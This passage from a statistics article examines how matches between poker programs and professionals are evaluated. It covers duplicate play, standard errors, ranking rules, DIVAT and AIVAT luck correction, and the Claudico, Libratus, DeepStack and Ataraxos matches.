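*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports matches between Cepheus, a nearly perfect limit hold'em program, and older programs, with a million pairs of hands against each. (The figure in the table is based on reading their margin of error as a 95% interval.) Duplicate play helps most when the two programs make similar decisions. It helps least with GS2, which Kan found often called late in the hand where Hyperborean folded with the same cards.

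### What cancels and what remains

The seat advantage cancels exactly, and in limit hold'em it is large. Bowling and colleagues calculated that in equilibrium the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/hand. These bounds hold because Cepheus wins at least the lower figure on average as dealer against any opponent, and loses at most the upper figure on average in the other seat.

This is well above the 50 mbb/hand that professionals consider a sizable edge. If one of two identical programs were always the dealer, it would have an 80% chance of a statistically significant lead after about 25,000 hands. Alternating seats prevents this in an ordinary match, so the additional benefit of a duplicate match comes from giving both programs the same cards.

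Playing the same cards from both seats does not fully cancel luck once the two hands are played differently. Kan illustrates this with two imaginary players, Alice and Bob. In the first hand Alice has a ten and a six, and makes three tens on the flop and a full house on the river. Bob has a jack and a five, bets and raises with his two pair, and loses 11 small bets. In the replay Bob has the ten and the six but plays them more slowly, Alice folds on the river, and he wins only 6. Alice finishes 5 small bets ahead over the two hands, although the cards favored each player once.

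Kan concludes that Alice played better in this pair, but a single pair is weak evidence of who would win in the long run. If Alice had folded earlier in the replay, the remaining public cards would have affected the result of only one of the two hands. The programs' random choices have a similar effect. If two copies of a program that never randomizes played each other, their results would cancel exactly, but PsOpti4 bluffs at random, so it can act differently with the same cards.

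Programs that learn during a match add another source of variation. Billings and Kan give the example of Vexbot, a program from Alberta that could be wildly aggressive in one run and passive in another. It learns different things when it holds the opponent's cards in the second half, so its style may be quite different from the first.

### Measuring the error in blocks

In the 2006 bankroll tournament, each pairing played 20 duplicate matches of 2,000 hands. The organisers calculated the standard error from the spread of the 20 matches' average payoffs instead of from single hands. Because the programs restarted for each match, this method works even if a program adapts and so makes the hands within a match depend on one another.

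Littman and Zinkevich call the resulting margins standard deviations, but they are standard errors of the winning rate. Kan's figures confirm this, since a standard deviation of 2.445 small bets per pair, divided by the square root of 20,000 pairs, gives the margin of 17 mbb/hand between Hyperborean and BluffBot. An ordinary match of the same length would have had a standard error of about 25 mbb/hand, and Hyperborean's lead of 51 would barely have been significant.

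The series tournament had only six duplicate matches per pairing, and Littman and Zinkevich acknowledge having less confidence in its standard deviations. Their caution was justified, because for Hyperborean against GS2 the six averages gave a standard error of 8 mbb/hand, while Kan's figure for individual pairs gives 38. Hyperborean's lead of 184 mbb/hand was large enough to be significant with either standard error. BluffBot led GS2 by 120 mbb/hand with a standard error of 41. Using the multiplier for six values, 2.57, the 95% interval for that lead runs from about 15 to 225.

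Repeating the same cards too often causes a different problem. In 2016 the organisers of the competition, which by then was for no-limit programs, ran extra matches to separate the top four, but a software error made every extra match use the same sequence of cards. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, wrote that this left an effective sample size of two between the top programs. Spice and Froelich, in *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition*, report that the error had put Baby Tartanian8 third in the elimination ranking. It came first after new matches with different cards.

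### Two humans against two copies of Polaris

A match between one person and a program can't be a duplicate match in the usual sense, because the person's memory can't be cleared before the cards are replayed from the other seat. Kan notes that experienced players recognised repeated hands even after a delay of several thousand hands.

In 2007 the Alberta group got round this by having two poker professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, play against two copies of its program Polaris. Each man was dealt the same cards as the other man's opponent, and the two men could not communicate. Adding their winnings cancels the luck of the deal much as a replay does. However, the result measures the two men as a team, and differences between their styles make the hands diverge more often.

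The rules in the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* (2007) set four sessions of 500 duplicate hands. Several parties supplied the random seeds for the shuffles so that no single party could control the cards. A session counted as a "statistical tie" if the teams finished within 25 small bets of each other, or $250 at the stakes used. The rules give this margin as 0.05 small bets per hand, but 500 duplicate hands are 1,000 hands played, so the margin is 25 mbb per hand played.

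| Session | Eslami | Laak | Team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$395 | −$465 | −$70 | draw |
| 2 | −$2,495 | +$1,570 | −$925 | Polaris won |
| 3 | −$635 | +$1,455 | +$820 | humans won |
| 4 | +$460 | +$110 | +$570 | humans won |
| Total | −$2,275 | +$2,670 | +$395 | humans won |

The threshold for a draw, 25 small bets, was much too narrow. Judging by the standard deviations for PsOpti4 against PsOpti6 and for Hyperborean against BluffBot, the team's total over 500 pairs has a standard error of roughly 73 to 110 small bets, so two equally strong teams would finish within 25 small bets of each other in only about 18% to 27% of sessions. By the usual 95% standard, the threshold should have been at least 140 small bets, which would have made all four sessions draws.

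The humans' overall lead was about 10 mbb/hand. The University of Alberta reported no statistically significant difference in skill, and noted in its summary of the match that the $395 could have come from one or two hands in which Polaris folded and a human with the same cards did not. The match had 1,995 pairs, but would have needed about 8,000 to 19,000 for an 80% chance of detecting a professional-sized edge of 50 mbb/hand. Bowling and colleagues note that Polaris narrowly won a second match the next year.

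### Total winnings or successive elimination

The ranking also depends on how the organisers combine the pairwise results. The total-winnings rule ranks programs by their average payoff against the whole field. Rubin and Watson (2011), in *Computer poker*, describe the main alternative, instant run-off, which repeatedly eliminates the lowest scorer. Gibson applied this method to Kuhn poker.

The 2008 no-limit event shows how much this matters. The table gives average winnings in small bets per hand after 100,000 hands per pairing, from the *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008).

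| Program | All four programs | Without Ballarat | Final two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartanian2-Beta | +1.378 | −0.618 | – |
| BluffBot 3.0 | +1.023 | +0.251 | −0.109 |
| Hyperborean08 | +0.954 | +0.367 | +0.109 |
| Ballarat | −3.355 | – | – |

Tartanian2-Beta had the highest total because it won 5.371 small bets per hand from Ballarat, more than twice as much as Hyperborean08 did. It lost to the other two programs, so it was last once Ballarat was eliminated. The elimination rule reversed the order of the top three.

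The limit event of the same year, in which nine programs played 60,000 hands per pairing, had a similar outcome. GS4-Beta, from Carnegie Mellon, came first in total winnings although it lost to each of the next four programs. It won about 700 mbb/hand from each of the two weakest programs, and it falls to fifth place if those two are left out of the averages. An equilibrium version of Hyperborean beat all eight opponents but finished third in total winnings.

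Ranking by total winnings thus rewards a program that wins a lot from weak opponents, even if it loses some to strong ones, whereas elimination rewards one that loses little to strong opponents, which favors strategies close to equilibrium. Those strategies aren't necessarily safe, though, because beating the other finalists is much easier than holding up against a best response.

A program that exploits weak opponents also gains little when few of them enter. In 2012 the Alberta team entered an adaptive program in the limit event decided by total winnings, and it came fourth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, a member of the team suspected that many other entrants were near equilibrium and left it little to exploit. Slumbot, an approximate equilibrium, won under both rules. In the no-limit event, Hyperborean beat every opponent head-to-head but came second in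 total winnings, behind a program that took more from the weaker entrants.

Both rules can leave close results undecided. Waugh (2017), in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, gives total winnings of 330 mbb/hand for Intermission and 327 for PokerBot5, with 95% intervals of about ±11. Their order was significant with only about 65% confidence. Assuming the two averages are independent, confirming that gap with 80% probability would take about 70 times as many hands. Waugh called the cost of settling the order prohibitive. PokerBot5 finished fifth under the elimination rule.

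### DIVAT: scoring decisions instead of cards

Duplicate matches reduce luck by arranging the cards. Another approach is to deal the cards normally and score how the players bet. In 2006 the Alberta group tried this for limit hold'em with the Ignorant Value Assessment Tool, or DIVAT (the D stands for Darse Billings). It compares each player's betting with one fixed baseline policy, the same for both players.

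The baseline never bluffs or sets traps. It rates a hand between 0 and 1, mainly by the share of possible opposing hands it beats, and ignores the betting in earlier rounds. Before the river, it bets with a rating of at least 0.58 and raises a bet with at least 0.825. Facing a bet of b into a pot of p, it folds if the rating is below b/(p + b) plus a margin of 0.10 on the turn or 0.075 on the flop.

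For each betting round, DIVAT uses all the cards, including the opponent's, to calculate how much a player could expect to win after the actual betting and after the baseline betting. The difference is the player's score for the round. Billings and Kan work through a hand in which Alfred has the ace and king of clubs and Betty has the seven and six of hearts. The flop gives Alfred a pair of kings. The last card, a four, gives Betty a straight, and she wins 11 small bets. The amounts below, in small bets, are what each player put in during the round.

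| Round | Actual betting | Baseline | Alfred's chance of winning | Alfred's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 3 each | 2 each | 60.4% | +0.207 |
| Flop | 2 each | 1 each | 76.4% | +0.527 |
| Turn | Alfred bets 2, Betty calls | Alfred bets 2, Betty folds | 90.9% | +0.727 |
| River | 4 each | 4 each | 0% | 0 |

Before the flop, each player put in one small bet more than the baseline would have. Alfred could expect to get back 60.4% of those two bets, or 1.207, for a gain of 0.207. On the turn, Betty's rating was 0.215. The baseline folds anything below 2/12 + 0.10, or 0.267, so it would have folded and given Alfred the 5 small bets she had already put in. Betty called instead, and the pot grew to 14 small bets, 7 of them Alfred's. His expected profit became 0.909 × 14 − 7 = 5.73, a gain of 0.73.

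On the river Alfred lost four more small bets, but the baseline would have lost the same amount, so he scores zero for that round. Over the whole hand he scores +1.46, although he lost 11 small bets. The river card had lowered his expected winnings by 12.7, which DIVAT treats as luck.

This simple version ignores future betting when it values a hand. A more refined version plays out every possible run of future cards with both players following the baseline, and gives Alfred +1.19. Billings and Kan cite a proof that this version is unbiased. A new card can raise or lower a player's expected winnings but on average leaves them unchanged, so subtracting the effect of the cards removes noise without changing the long-run average. AIVAT, a later method, uses the same idea.

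For PsOpti4 against PsOpti6, DIVAT cut the standard deviation from 4.75 to about 1.93 small bets per hand. The winner's edge was 112 mbb/hand. Billings and Kan estimated the match length needed for 95% confidence, and the table converts their figures to hands actually played.

| Method | Hands played |
|---|---|
| Winnings only | 7,260 |
| Duplicate match | 1,740 (870 pairs) |
| DIVAT | 1,200 |
| Duplicate match and DIVAT | 900 (450 pairs) |

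An 80% chance of detection would take about twice as many hands in each case. DIVAT alone needs fewer hands than a duplicate match, and combining the two reduces the number only a little further. Billings and Kan expected this overlap, since both methods correct for hands in which a strong holding faces a stronger one.

DIVAT also works when a person plays, because it doesn't require replaying any hands. An expert known online as "thecount" won 48 mbb/hand from PsOpti1 over 7,030 hands, with a standard error of 69. DIVAT estimated his advantage at only 11 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 25. Neither figure is significantly different from zero. When Billings and Kan made the baseline's turn settings looser, tighter, more aggressive or more conservative, the estimate stayed between 10.5 and 13.4.

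A DIVAT score for a single hand doesn't reliably measure how well someone played it. A bluff that loses value in one hand can bring a gain many hands later, and there are often several equally good actions where the baseline has only one. The score also depends on the situations a player happens to face, since a strong hand is usually easier to play correctly than a mediocre one. DIVAT also needs both players' private cards, even when one of them folds without showing. A poker server can record these cards, but a player at an ordinary table doesn't have that record.

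## Claudico and Libratus: how many hands a match against professionals needs

The Polaris matches used limit hold'em. Pots can be much larger in no-limit hold'em, so luck has a larger effect and a match needs more hands. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, led by Tuomas Sandholm, held two heads-up no-limit matches against professionals at Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh. Their program Claudico lost an 80,000-hand match in 2015, and its successor Libratus won a 120,000-hand match in 2017.

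### Cards, stacks and prizes

Sam Ganzfried built Claudico with Sandholm and Noam Brown. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes it as an improved version of Tartanian7, which had beaten every opponent with statistical significance in the 2014 computer poker competition. Four specialists in heads-up play, Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, each played 20,000 hands against Claudico between April 24 and May 8. Burch and colleagues count thirteen days of play, or about 1,500 hands per person per day.

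The organisers mirrored the cards, as in the match with Laak and Eslami. Polk and Les were one pair and Kim and Li the other, and partners sat in different rooms. Both sides started every hand with 200 big blinds (20,000 chips).

The chips had no cash value, so the organisers used a $100,000 purse to give the players a reason to try. Everyone received at least $10,000. The remaining $60,000 went to the top three in proportion to how far each finished ahead of the lowest scorer. If x₁ to x₄ are the four results from highest to lowest, player i received

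$$\$10{,}000 + \$60{,}000\cdot\frac{x_i-x_4}{x_1+x_2+x_3-3x_4}$$

The chip totals below come from *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015). The other columns are calculated from them.

| Player | Chips won | Winning rate (mbb/hand) | Prize by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | +529,033 | +265 | $44,700 |
| Polk | +213,671 | +107 | $26,700 |
| Kim | +70,491 | +35 | $18,600 |
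| Les | −80,482 | −40 | $10,000 |
| Team | +732,713 | +92 | $100,000 |

The prizes depended on individual results, but mirrored cards correct for luck only in the partners' combined results, which were +150 mbb/hand for Li and Kim and +33 for Polk and Les. Because of the guaranteed minimum, a player far behind the others could also gamble without risking any prize money.

The 2017 match had the same structure and a larger prize pool. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports a pool of $200,000, with $20,000 guaranteed to each player and $120,000 divided according to performance relative to the lowest scorer. Kim and Les returned, joined by Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay, and the four played 30,000 hands each over 20 days. Stacks again started every hand at 200 big blinds.

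### The standard error of Claudico's loss

The professionals' lead of 732,713 chips is 7,327 big blinds, or 91.6 mbb/hand over 80,000 hands. To judge it, a tester needs the standard deviation per hand. The self-play match described earlier, with stacks of 100 big blinds, had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. With that value the standard error is

$$\frac{13}{\sqrt{80{,}000}} \approx 0.046 \text{ big blinds} = 46 \text{ mbb/hand}$$

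The lead is then 1.99 standard errors, just above the usual threshold of 1.96, and the 95% interval runs from about +2 to +182 mbb/hand.

Ganzfried reports that the result was significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level. If these are two-sided tests, the lead was between 1.645 and 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error was between 47 and 56 mbb/hand. Multiplying by √80,000 gives an effective standard deviation of 13.2 to 15.7 big blinds per hand, slightly more than in the self-play match.

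Stacks of 200 big blinds raised the variance in both matches by allowing larger pots, while mirrored cards lowered it. The later match between DeepStack and professionals gives a rough idea of the size of these effects, because it also reset the stacks but didn't mirror the cards. Burch and colleagues report that the 95% interval for its raw result was ±220 mbb/hand after 44,852 hands, which implies a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds. Without mirrored cards, and with that standard deviation, Claudico's loss would have been barely more than one standard error.

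If mirroring explains the whole drop from 24 to about 14, the correlation between the two halves of a pair was about −0.66, within the range of −0.30 to −0.88 found for limit programs. But DeepStack's opponents varied widely in strength and style, which probably explains some of the extra variance.

### Was it a tie?

Carnegie Mellon's announcement, by Spice and Watts, called the match a "statistical tie", which Sandholm described as a tremendous achievement. Polk disagreed, saying "I wouldn't say that's a tie" and that the humans had the edge (Crowe, 2015, *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*). Ganzfried, although he helped build Claudico, called the match a relatively decisive win for the humans.

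Sandholm argued that the lead was less than half of one percent of the $170 million in chips bet. The figure is right (0.43%), but it doesn't show whether the lead was due to luck. A sizable professional edge of 50 mbb/hand would earn 400,000 chips over 80,000 hands, or 0.24% of the amount bet. By this standard, such an edge would look like a tie after any number of hands, because the winnings and the amount bet grow together.

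The lack of significance at the 95% level is a better argument, but it doesn't show that the two sides were equal. With a standard deviation of 14 big blinds, the standard error is 49 mbb/hand, and the interval for the humans' edge runs from about −5 to +189. A tie is near the low end of that range, and an edge of 150 fits the data about as well as an edge of 30.

To show a tie, the tester would choose a margin in advance, such as ±50 mbb/hand, and check that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. An interval from 80,000 hands is about 194 mbb/hand wide, so it could not have fit inside that margin whatever the result. The match had about a 17% chance of detecting a true edge of 50 mbb/hand, and the edge would have had to be at least about 140 mbb/hand for that chance to reach 80%. At most, the result supports the conclusion that the humans were probably better, by an unknown amount.

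Professionals judge each other on weaker evidence. Ganzfried mentions two challenge matches of 15,000 hands each, in which Kim beat Nick Frame by 139 mbb/hand and Polk beat Ben Sulsky by 247. Even if the standard deviation were only 13 big blinds per hand, the standard error over 15,000 hands would be 106 mbb/hand, which puts Kim's lead at 1.3 standard errors and Polk's at 2.3.

### A significant lead at halfway

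Crowe (2015) reports in *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI* that the professionals led by 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Poker Pros Win Against AI, But Experts Peg Match As Statistical Draw* pointed out the apparent contradiction that a lead of around 600,000 chips had counted as significant at halfway but the larger final lead had not.

Both statements can be true because the lead that luck alone can produce grows with the square root of the number of hands. With a standard deviation of 14 big blinds, or 1,400 chips, the thresholds are:

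| Hands played | Lead needed for 95% significance | Actual lead |
|---|---|---|
| 42,100 | 1.96 × 1,400 × √42,100 ≈ 563,000 chips | 626,892 |
| 80,000 | 1.96 × 1,400 × √80,000 ≈ 776,000 chips | 732,713 |

Between the two dates, the threshold rose by about 213,000 chips, while the lead grew by only about 106,000. If the organisers had stopped halfway, they could have announced a statistically significant human win. Stopping early is safe only with a method designed for it, such as the one in *AV-AIVAT* (2026), whose error bounds are meant to hold whenever the match ends.

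The humans won 149 mbb/hand in the first part and 28 in the rest. Claudico's developers changed the program during the match, but the difference of 121 has a standard error of about 99, so luck could easily account for the improvement.

### Libratus, and the price of precision

Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives Libratus's final lead as 1,766,250 chips. That is 17,662 big blinds, or 147 mbb/hand over 120,000 hands. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the standard error is 37.5 mbb/hand, so the lead is 3.9 standard errors above zero.

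Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, the probability of a result at least this extreme if neither side had an advantage. For a two-sided test that corresponds to 3.7 standard errors, and for a one-sided test to 3.5. Working backwards, the standard error was about 40 mbb/hand and the standard deviation about 14 big blinds, in line with the Claudico match. The agreement suggests that 14 is a reasonable planning figure for professionals playing with 200-blind stacks and some control of luck. (Burch and colleagues describe the methods in the Libratus match as more basic than their own.)

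The next table applies the precision formula to three standard deviations. The last column assumes the pace of the Libratus match, in which four professionals together played 6,000 hands a day.

| 95% interval | s = 13 (self-play, 100-blind stacks) | s = 14 (implied by the two matches) | s = 24 (200-blind stacks, raw chips) | Days of play at s = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±100 mbb/hand | 65,000 hands | 75,000 | 221,000 | 13 |
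| ±50 mbb/hand | 260,000 | 301,000 | 885,000 | 50 |
| ±10 mbb/hand | 6.5 million | 7.5 million | 22 million | 1,255 |

As before, an 80% chance of detecting an edge takes about twice as many hands. A match of 120,000 hands was enough for Libratus because it won by nearly three times 50 mbb/hand, a sizable professional edge. If its true margin had been 50 mbb/hand, a match of that length would have given a significant result only about a quarter of the time.

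Libratus also finished ahead of each of the four professionals, but each played only 30,000 hands. The standard error of one professional's result is at least 80 mbb/hand, and higher if the calculation leaves out the partner's mirrored hands, so these individual wins are much less certain than the team result.

### When the players change during the match

All of these calculations treat the hands as independent draws from one fixed contest, but in both matches the players changed how they played. Ganzfried gives an example of a weakness the professionals could look for. Claudico had a precomputed strategy for a limited set of bet sizes, and it treated any other bet as one of the nearest sizes, chosen at random. If a person bet 100 chips into a pot of 500 and the nearest sizes were a check and a quarter of the pot, Claudico treated the bet as a check one time in six, and from then on it had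 the wrong pot size.

In one hand Claudico folded an ace and a four after putting in nearly half its stack, because it looked up a strategy for a much smaller pot. Polk considered this kind of mismatch its biggest weakness. An opponent who notices such an error can provoke it again.

Partway through the match, the developers also stopped Claudico from making very large bets on the river, because it chose poor hands to bluff with. Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the players' own analysis, those bets had been making money.

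Libratus changed every night. Each day it recorded which first-round bet sizes the professionals used most and how far they were from the sizes already in its strategy. Overnight, a supercomputer calculated responses to about three of these sizes. The professionals also studied Libratus's play together. Brown and Sandholm say their p-value treats the hands as independent and identically distributed, and they describe the p-value as a source of intuition about the variance. They argue in a note that this treatment is "not entirely inappropriate" because both sides adapted.

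That reason is weak, since two adapting players are no more independent than one. There is a better justification. Let mᵢ be Libratus's expected payoff in hand i, given everything that happened before it. This number may drift as either side learns. But the difference between the actual payoff and mᵢ averages zero whatever came before, because the deck is freshly shuffled and the stacks start full. These differences are therefore uncorrelated from one hand to the next, and their variances add just as they would for independent hands. (With mirrored cards, the same argument applies to pairs.)

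So the usual standard error is still roughly correct, but it applies to the average of the mᵢ. That average is Libratus's advantage over these 120,000 hands, including the effects of its overnight repairs and the professionals' experiments. It isn't the winning rate of any single version of Libratus, and it doesn't predict what the professionals would have won from a frozen copy after another month of study.

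Developers should also consider adaptation when they interpret matches between programs. Brown and Sandholm found that removing rare actions from Libratus's precomputed strategy raised its result against Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 champion, from −8 ± 15 to +18 ± 21 mbb/hand. They note that this helps against programs that don't adjust but makes a strategy more predictable, and so more exploitable. The final Libratus did not remove rare actions in the last two betting rounds.

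Claudico had a related problem. It recalculated its play for the river on the assumption that the opponent had followed Claudico's own precomputed strategy up to that point. Schmid calls this method unsafe because an opponent can profit by playing differently. Brown and Sandholm measured the effect of unsafe solving in three reduced forms of hold'em small enough for exact calculation. It lowered exploitability in two of them but raised it from 41 to 397 mbb/hand in the third, where a safe method lowered it to 10.

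### Ataraxos: 20 games against a champion

Some games need far fewer plays. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, tested their program Ataraxos over 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% if a draw counts as half a win.

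A sign test is the simplest way to check this result. It ignores the draws and asks how often a player with an even chance in each decisive game would do at least as well. Of the 2¹⁶ equally likely sequences of 16 wins and losses, 16 contain exactly 15 wins and one contains 16, so

$$p=\frac{16+1}{2^{16}}=\frac{17}{65{,}536}\approx 0.00026$$

This matches the bound that Sokota and colleagues report, and it is close to the p-value for Libratus after 120,000 hands.

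The number of plays needed depends on the ratio of the average payoff to its standard deviation, and falls with the square of that ratio. With payoffs of +1, 0 and −1, Ataraxos averaged 0.7 per game with a standard deviation of about 0.57, a ratio of 1.2. For Libratus the ratio was 0.147 / 14, or about 0.01. One Stratego game in the Ataraxos match therefore gave as much evidence as more than 10,000 hands of poker.

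That was mostly because Ataraxos was much stronger than its opponent. Sokota and colleagues also ran four 50-game series in Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces per side, and some of the margins were much smaller. The last column shows the result of the same sign test for each series.

| Opponent | Wins–losses–draws | Score | Chance of at least as many wins between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
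| Axel Hangg | 29–17–4 | 62% | 5% |
| Sébastien Crot | 36–12–2 | 74% | 0.04% |
| Niemeijer, first series | 26–21–3 | 55% | 28% |
| Niemeijer, second series | 31–14–5 | 67% | 0.8% |

Fifty games weren't enough to show that Ataraxos was better than Niemeijer in their first Barrage series. In the second series, Ataraxos also searched ahead before each move. Sokota and colleagues say this version substantially outperformed the earlier one, but the gain of 12 percentage points is only 1.3 standard errors. The four series together give a p-value below 0.000013.

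### A champion who learns between games

Sokota and colleagues wanted Niemeijer to adapt to Ataraxos. They told him that the program would not adjust to his play, so any weakness he found would remain in the next game. They spread the 20 games over three weeks to give him time to rest and prepare, and paid him $1,000 plus $100 per win and $50 per draw. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered the arrangement a large handicap for the program.

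When a person learns in this way, the games are dependent, because what happens in game 5 changes the chances in game 6. Suppose a human has an even chance of finding a flaw just before a 20-game series, and wins 70% of the games with it and 30% without it. Over many such series the human wins half the games. If the games were independent, the number of wins would have a standard deviation of about 2.2. But the human usually finishes near 14 wins or near 6, so the actual standard deviation is about 4.5. A test that assumes independence would greatly understate the uncertainty about the next series.

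Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that the games were far from independent and identically distributed, and give the p-value only as what the test would have yielded if they had been. Ataraxos also played 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship and won 38, which adds evidence from other opponents and styles.

A cruder test avoids the assumption. Its null hypothesis is that in every game, whatever happened in the earlier ones, Ataraxos was no more likely to win than to lose. Under this hypothesis, Ataraxos had at most a one-half chance of winning any game, however Niemeijer adapted, so the probability of 15 or more wins in 20 games is at most 21,700 / 1,048,576, or about 2%. That is below the usual 5% threshold, even though the test counts all four draws against the program.

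The opponents' chance to learn a program's weaknesses matters as much as the score. In 2022 DeepMind's program DeepNash won 42 of 50 games (84%) on the website Gravon. Sokota and colleagues, whose program competes with DeepNash, point out that its opponents were far from the top level. The opponents also didn't know that they were playing a program, or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it, including Niemeijer, beat it.

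## DeepStack: subtracting luck from the result

Libratus needed 120,000 hands for a clear win over four professionals. DeepStack, another no-limit program, got a much more precise result from 44,852 hands against 33 professionals, in a study that ended a month before the Libratus match began. DeepStack's developers, at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, achieved this precision with AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, which estimates how much of each payoff came from luck and subtracts it.

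### Thirty-three professionals

The International Federation of Poker recruited the players, who came from 17 countries and described themselves as professionals. According to *DeepStack*, the researchers asked each of them to play 3,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em online between November 7 and December 12, 2016. Both sides started every hand with 200 big blinds.

DeepStack won 492 mbb/hand in chips, with a 95% interval of ±220. With AIVAT, the estimate was 486 ± 40. The standard error fell from about 112 mbb/hand to about 20, while the estimate barely changed.

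The correction matters more for individual players. The table gives DeepStack's winning rate in mbb/hand, with 95% intervals, against each of the eleven people who completed 3,000 hands.

| Player | Chips won by DeepStack | Corrected with AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | 70 ± 119 |
| Stanislav Voloshin | −65 ± 648 | 126 ± 103 |
| Prakshat Shrimankar | 174 ± 667 | 139 ± 97 |
| Ivan Shabalin | 153 ± 633 | 170 ± 99 |
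| Lucas Schaumann | 160 ± 576 | 207 ± 87 |
| Phil Laak | 774 ± 677 | 212 ± 143 |
| Kaishi Sun | 5 ± 729 | 363 ± 116 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −87 ± 753 | 411 ± 138 |
| Antonio Parlavecchio | 1,096 ± 962 | 618 ± 212 |
| Pol Dmit | 883 ± 793 | 1,008 ± 156 |
| Muskan Sethi | 2,144 ± 1,019 | 1,009 ± 184 |

Measured in chips, DeepStack had a statistically significant lead over four of the eleven players. After the AIVAT correction, it had a significant lead over ten of them. Three players finished ahead in chips, but by the AIVAT estimate all three owed their lead to luck. One of them, Sturc, won more than half a big blind per hand, but his corrected result is a small loss that may well be zero.

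The correction shows no clear sign of favoring DeepStack, whose developers applied it. The corrected estimate falls outside the chip count's interval for only two of the 33 players, Sturc and Sethi, which is about as many as chance would produce. The correction helps DeepStack in one of those cases and hurts it in the other.

### Players who stopped early

The other 22 players stopped before 3,000 hands, and one played only seven. DeepStack won 394 mbb/hand from the eleven who finished. Subtracting their results from the total shows that it won about 740 mbb/hand from the rest, over 11,852 hands. Most of those winnings came from five players who stopped after between 1,088 and 1,901 hands and lost about 850 mbb/hand as a group.

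The prizes may explain some of this. The researchers paid $5,000, $2,500 and $1,250 in Canadian dollars to the best three finishers, ranked by the corrected result, so a player who was far behind had no financial reason to go on. (Ranking by corrected results did at least remove most of the reward for gambling on a lucky streak.)

The overall figure of 486 therefore weights each opponent by how long they chose to play. Counting every player equally gives an average of about 530, but with an interval of roughly ±160, because a few of them played very few hands. The figure of 394 for players who finished is precise but leaves out the people who did worst. DeepStack won by all three measures, but the figures differ by more than the quoted margin of ±40, which covers only the luck within the hands played.

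Stopping early can also distort the average for a single player. If people quit after a bad start and continue after a good one, an unlucky player's average stays bad while a lucky player's moves back toward the true rate, so DeepStack looks better against individuals than it is. The total over all hands is much less distorted, because a decision to quit cannot change the expected payoff of hands already played. Subtracting luck also reduces the distortion, since most bad starts in no-limit hold'em are bad luck.

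### Control variates

AIVAT extends a standard technique from simulation. Let Y be the noisy quantity whose average the tester wants, such as the payoff of a hand. Let X be another quantity from the same hand, whose true average E[X] the tester already knows. X is then called a control variate, and the corrected payoff is

$$Y_b = Y - b\,(X - E[X])$$

The bracket averages zero, so Y_b has the same average as Y for any fixed number b. Its variance is

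$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_b)=\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2b\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)+b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best coefficient:

$$b^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

With this b, a share 1 − ρ² of the variance remains, where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. The textbook chapter *Variance Reduction Techniques* shows how steeply the gain depends on ρ. A correlation of 0.95 cuts the required sample to about a tenth, 0.90 to about a fifth and 0.70 only to about half.

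Kuhn poker gives an exact example. In the equilibrium with α = 0, seat 1's payoff has a variance of 449/324, or 1.386. Let X be +1 if seat 1 receives the higher card and −1 otherwise. The deck is symmetric, so X has mean 0 and variance 1. From the six deals in the earlier table, the covariance of X with the payoff is 19/18, which equals b* because X has variance 1. The squared correlation is 361/449, so 88/449 of the variance remains, or about 20%. A tester who subtracts 1.06 chips from seat 1's payoff when it has the higher card, and adds 1.06 when it does not, needs about a fifth as many hands to measure seat 1's disadvantage.

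However, the tester has to know b beforehand, because estimating it from the same hands introduces some bias. The poker methods below avoid this by setting b to 1 and using control variates that are already estimates in chips.

### Correcting for the cards

One variable for the whole hand misses most of the luck, because cards arrive at several points and their importance depends on the pot. A method called the advantage sum uses one control variate for each chance event. It needs a value function V, a rule that assigns an estimate of a player's final payoff to any situation in the game. When the dealer turns over a card o, the correction is

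$$\sum_c p(c)\,V(c)-V(o)$$

where p(c) is the probability of card c. This is the average value before the card minus the value after it. A lucky card makes the correction negative and an unlucky one makes it positive.

Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, proved that the corrected payoff is unbiased for any value function. They also proved that if the value function gives the true expected payoffs, no unbiased estimator that relies only on the known card probabilities has lower variance. DIVAT is an estimator of this kind that computes its values from a baseline betting policy.

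Writing a good baseline policy by hand takes expert knowledge, and DIVAT covers only two-player limit hold'em. White and Bowling, in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, replaced it with a value function learned from old hands. Their method, MIVAT, estimates the value from features such as the strength of each player's cards multiplied by the size of the pot. It chooses the weights that give the lowest variance on the training hands, which has an exact solution of the same form as b*. They then measured the variance on separate hands:

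| Game | Reduction in standard deviation | Reduction in hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player limit | 58% | 5.6 times |
| Two-player no-limit | 23% | 1.7 times |
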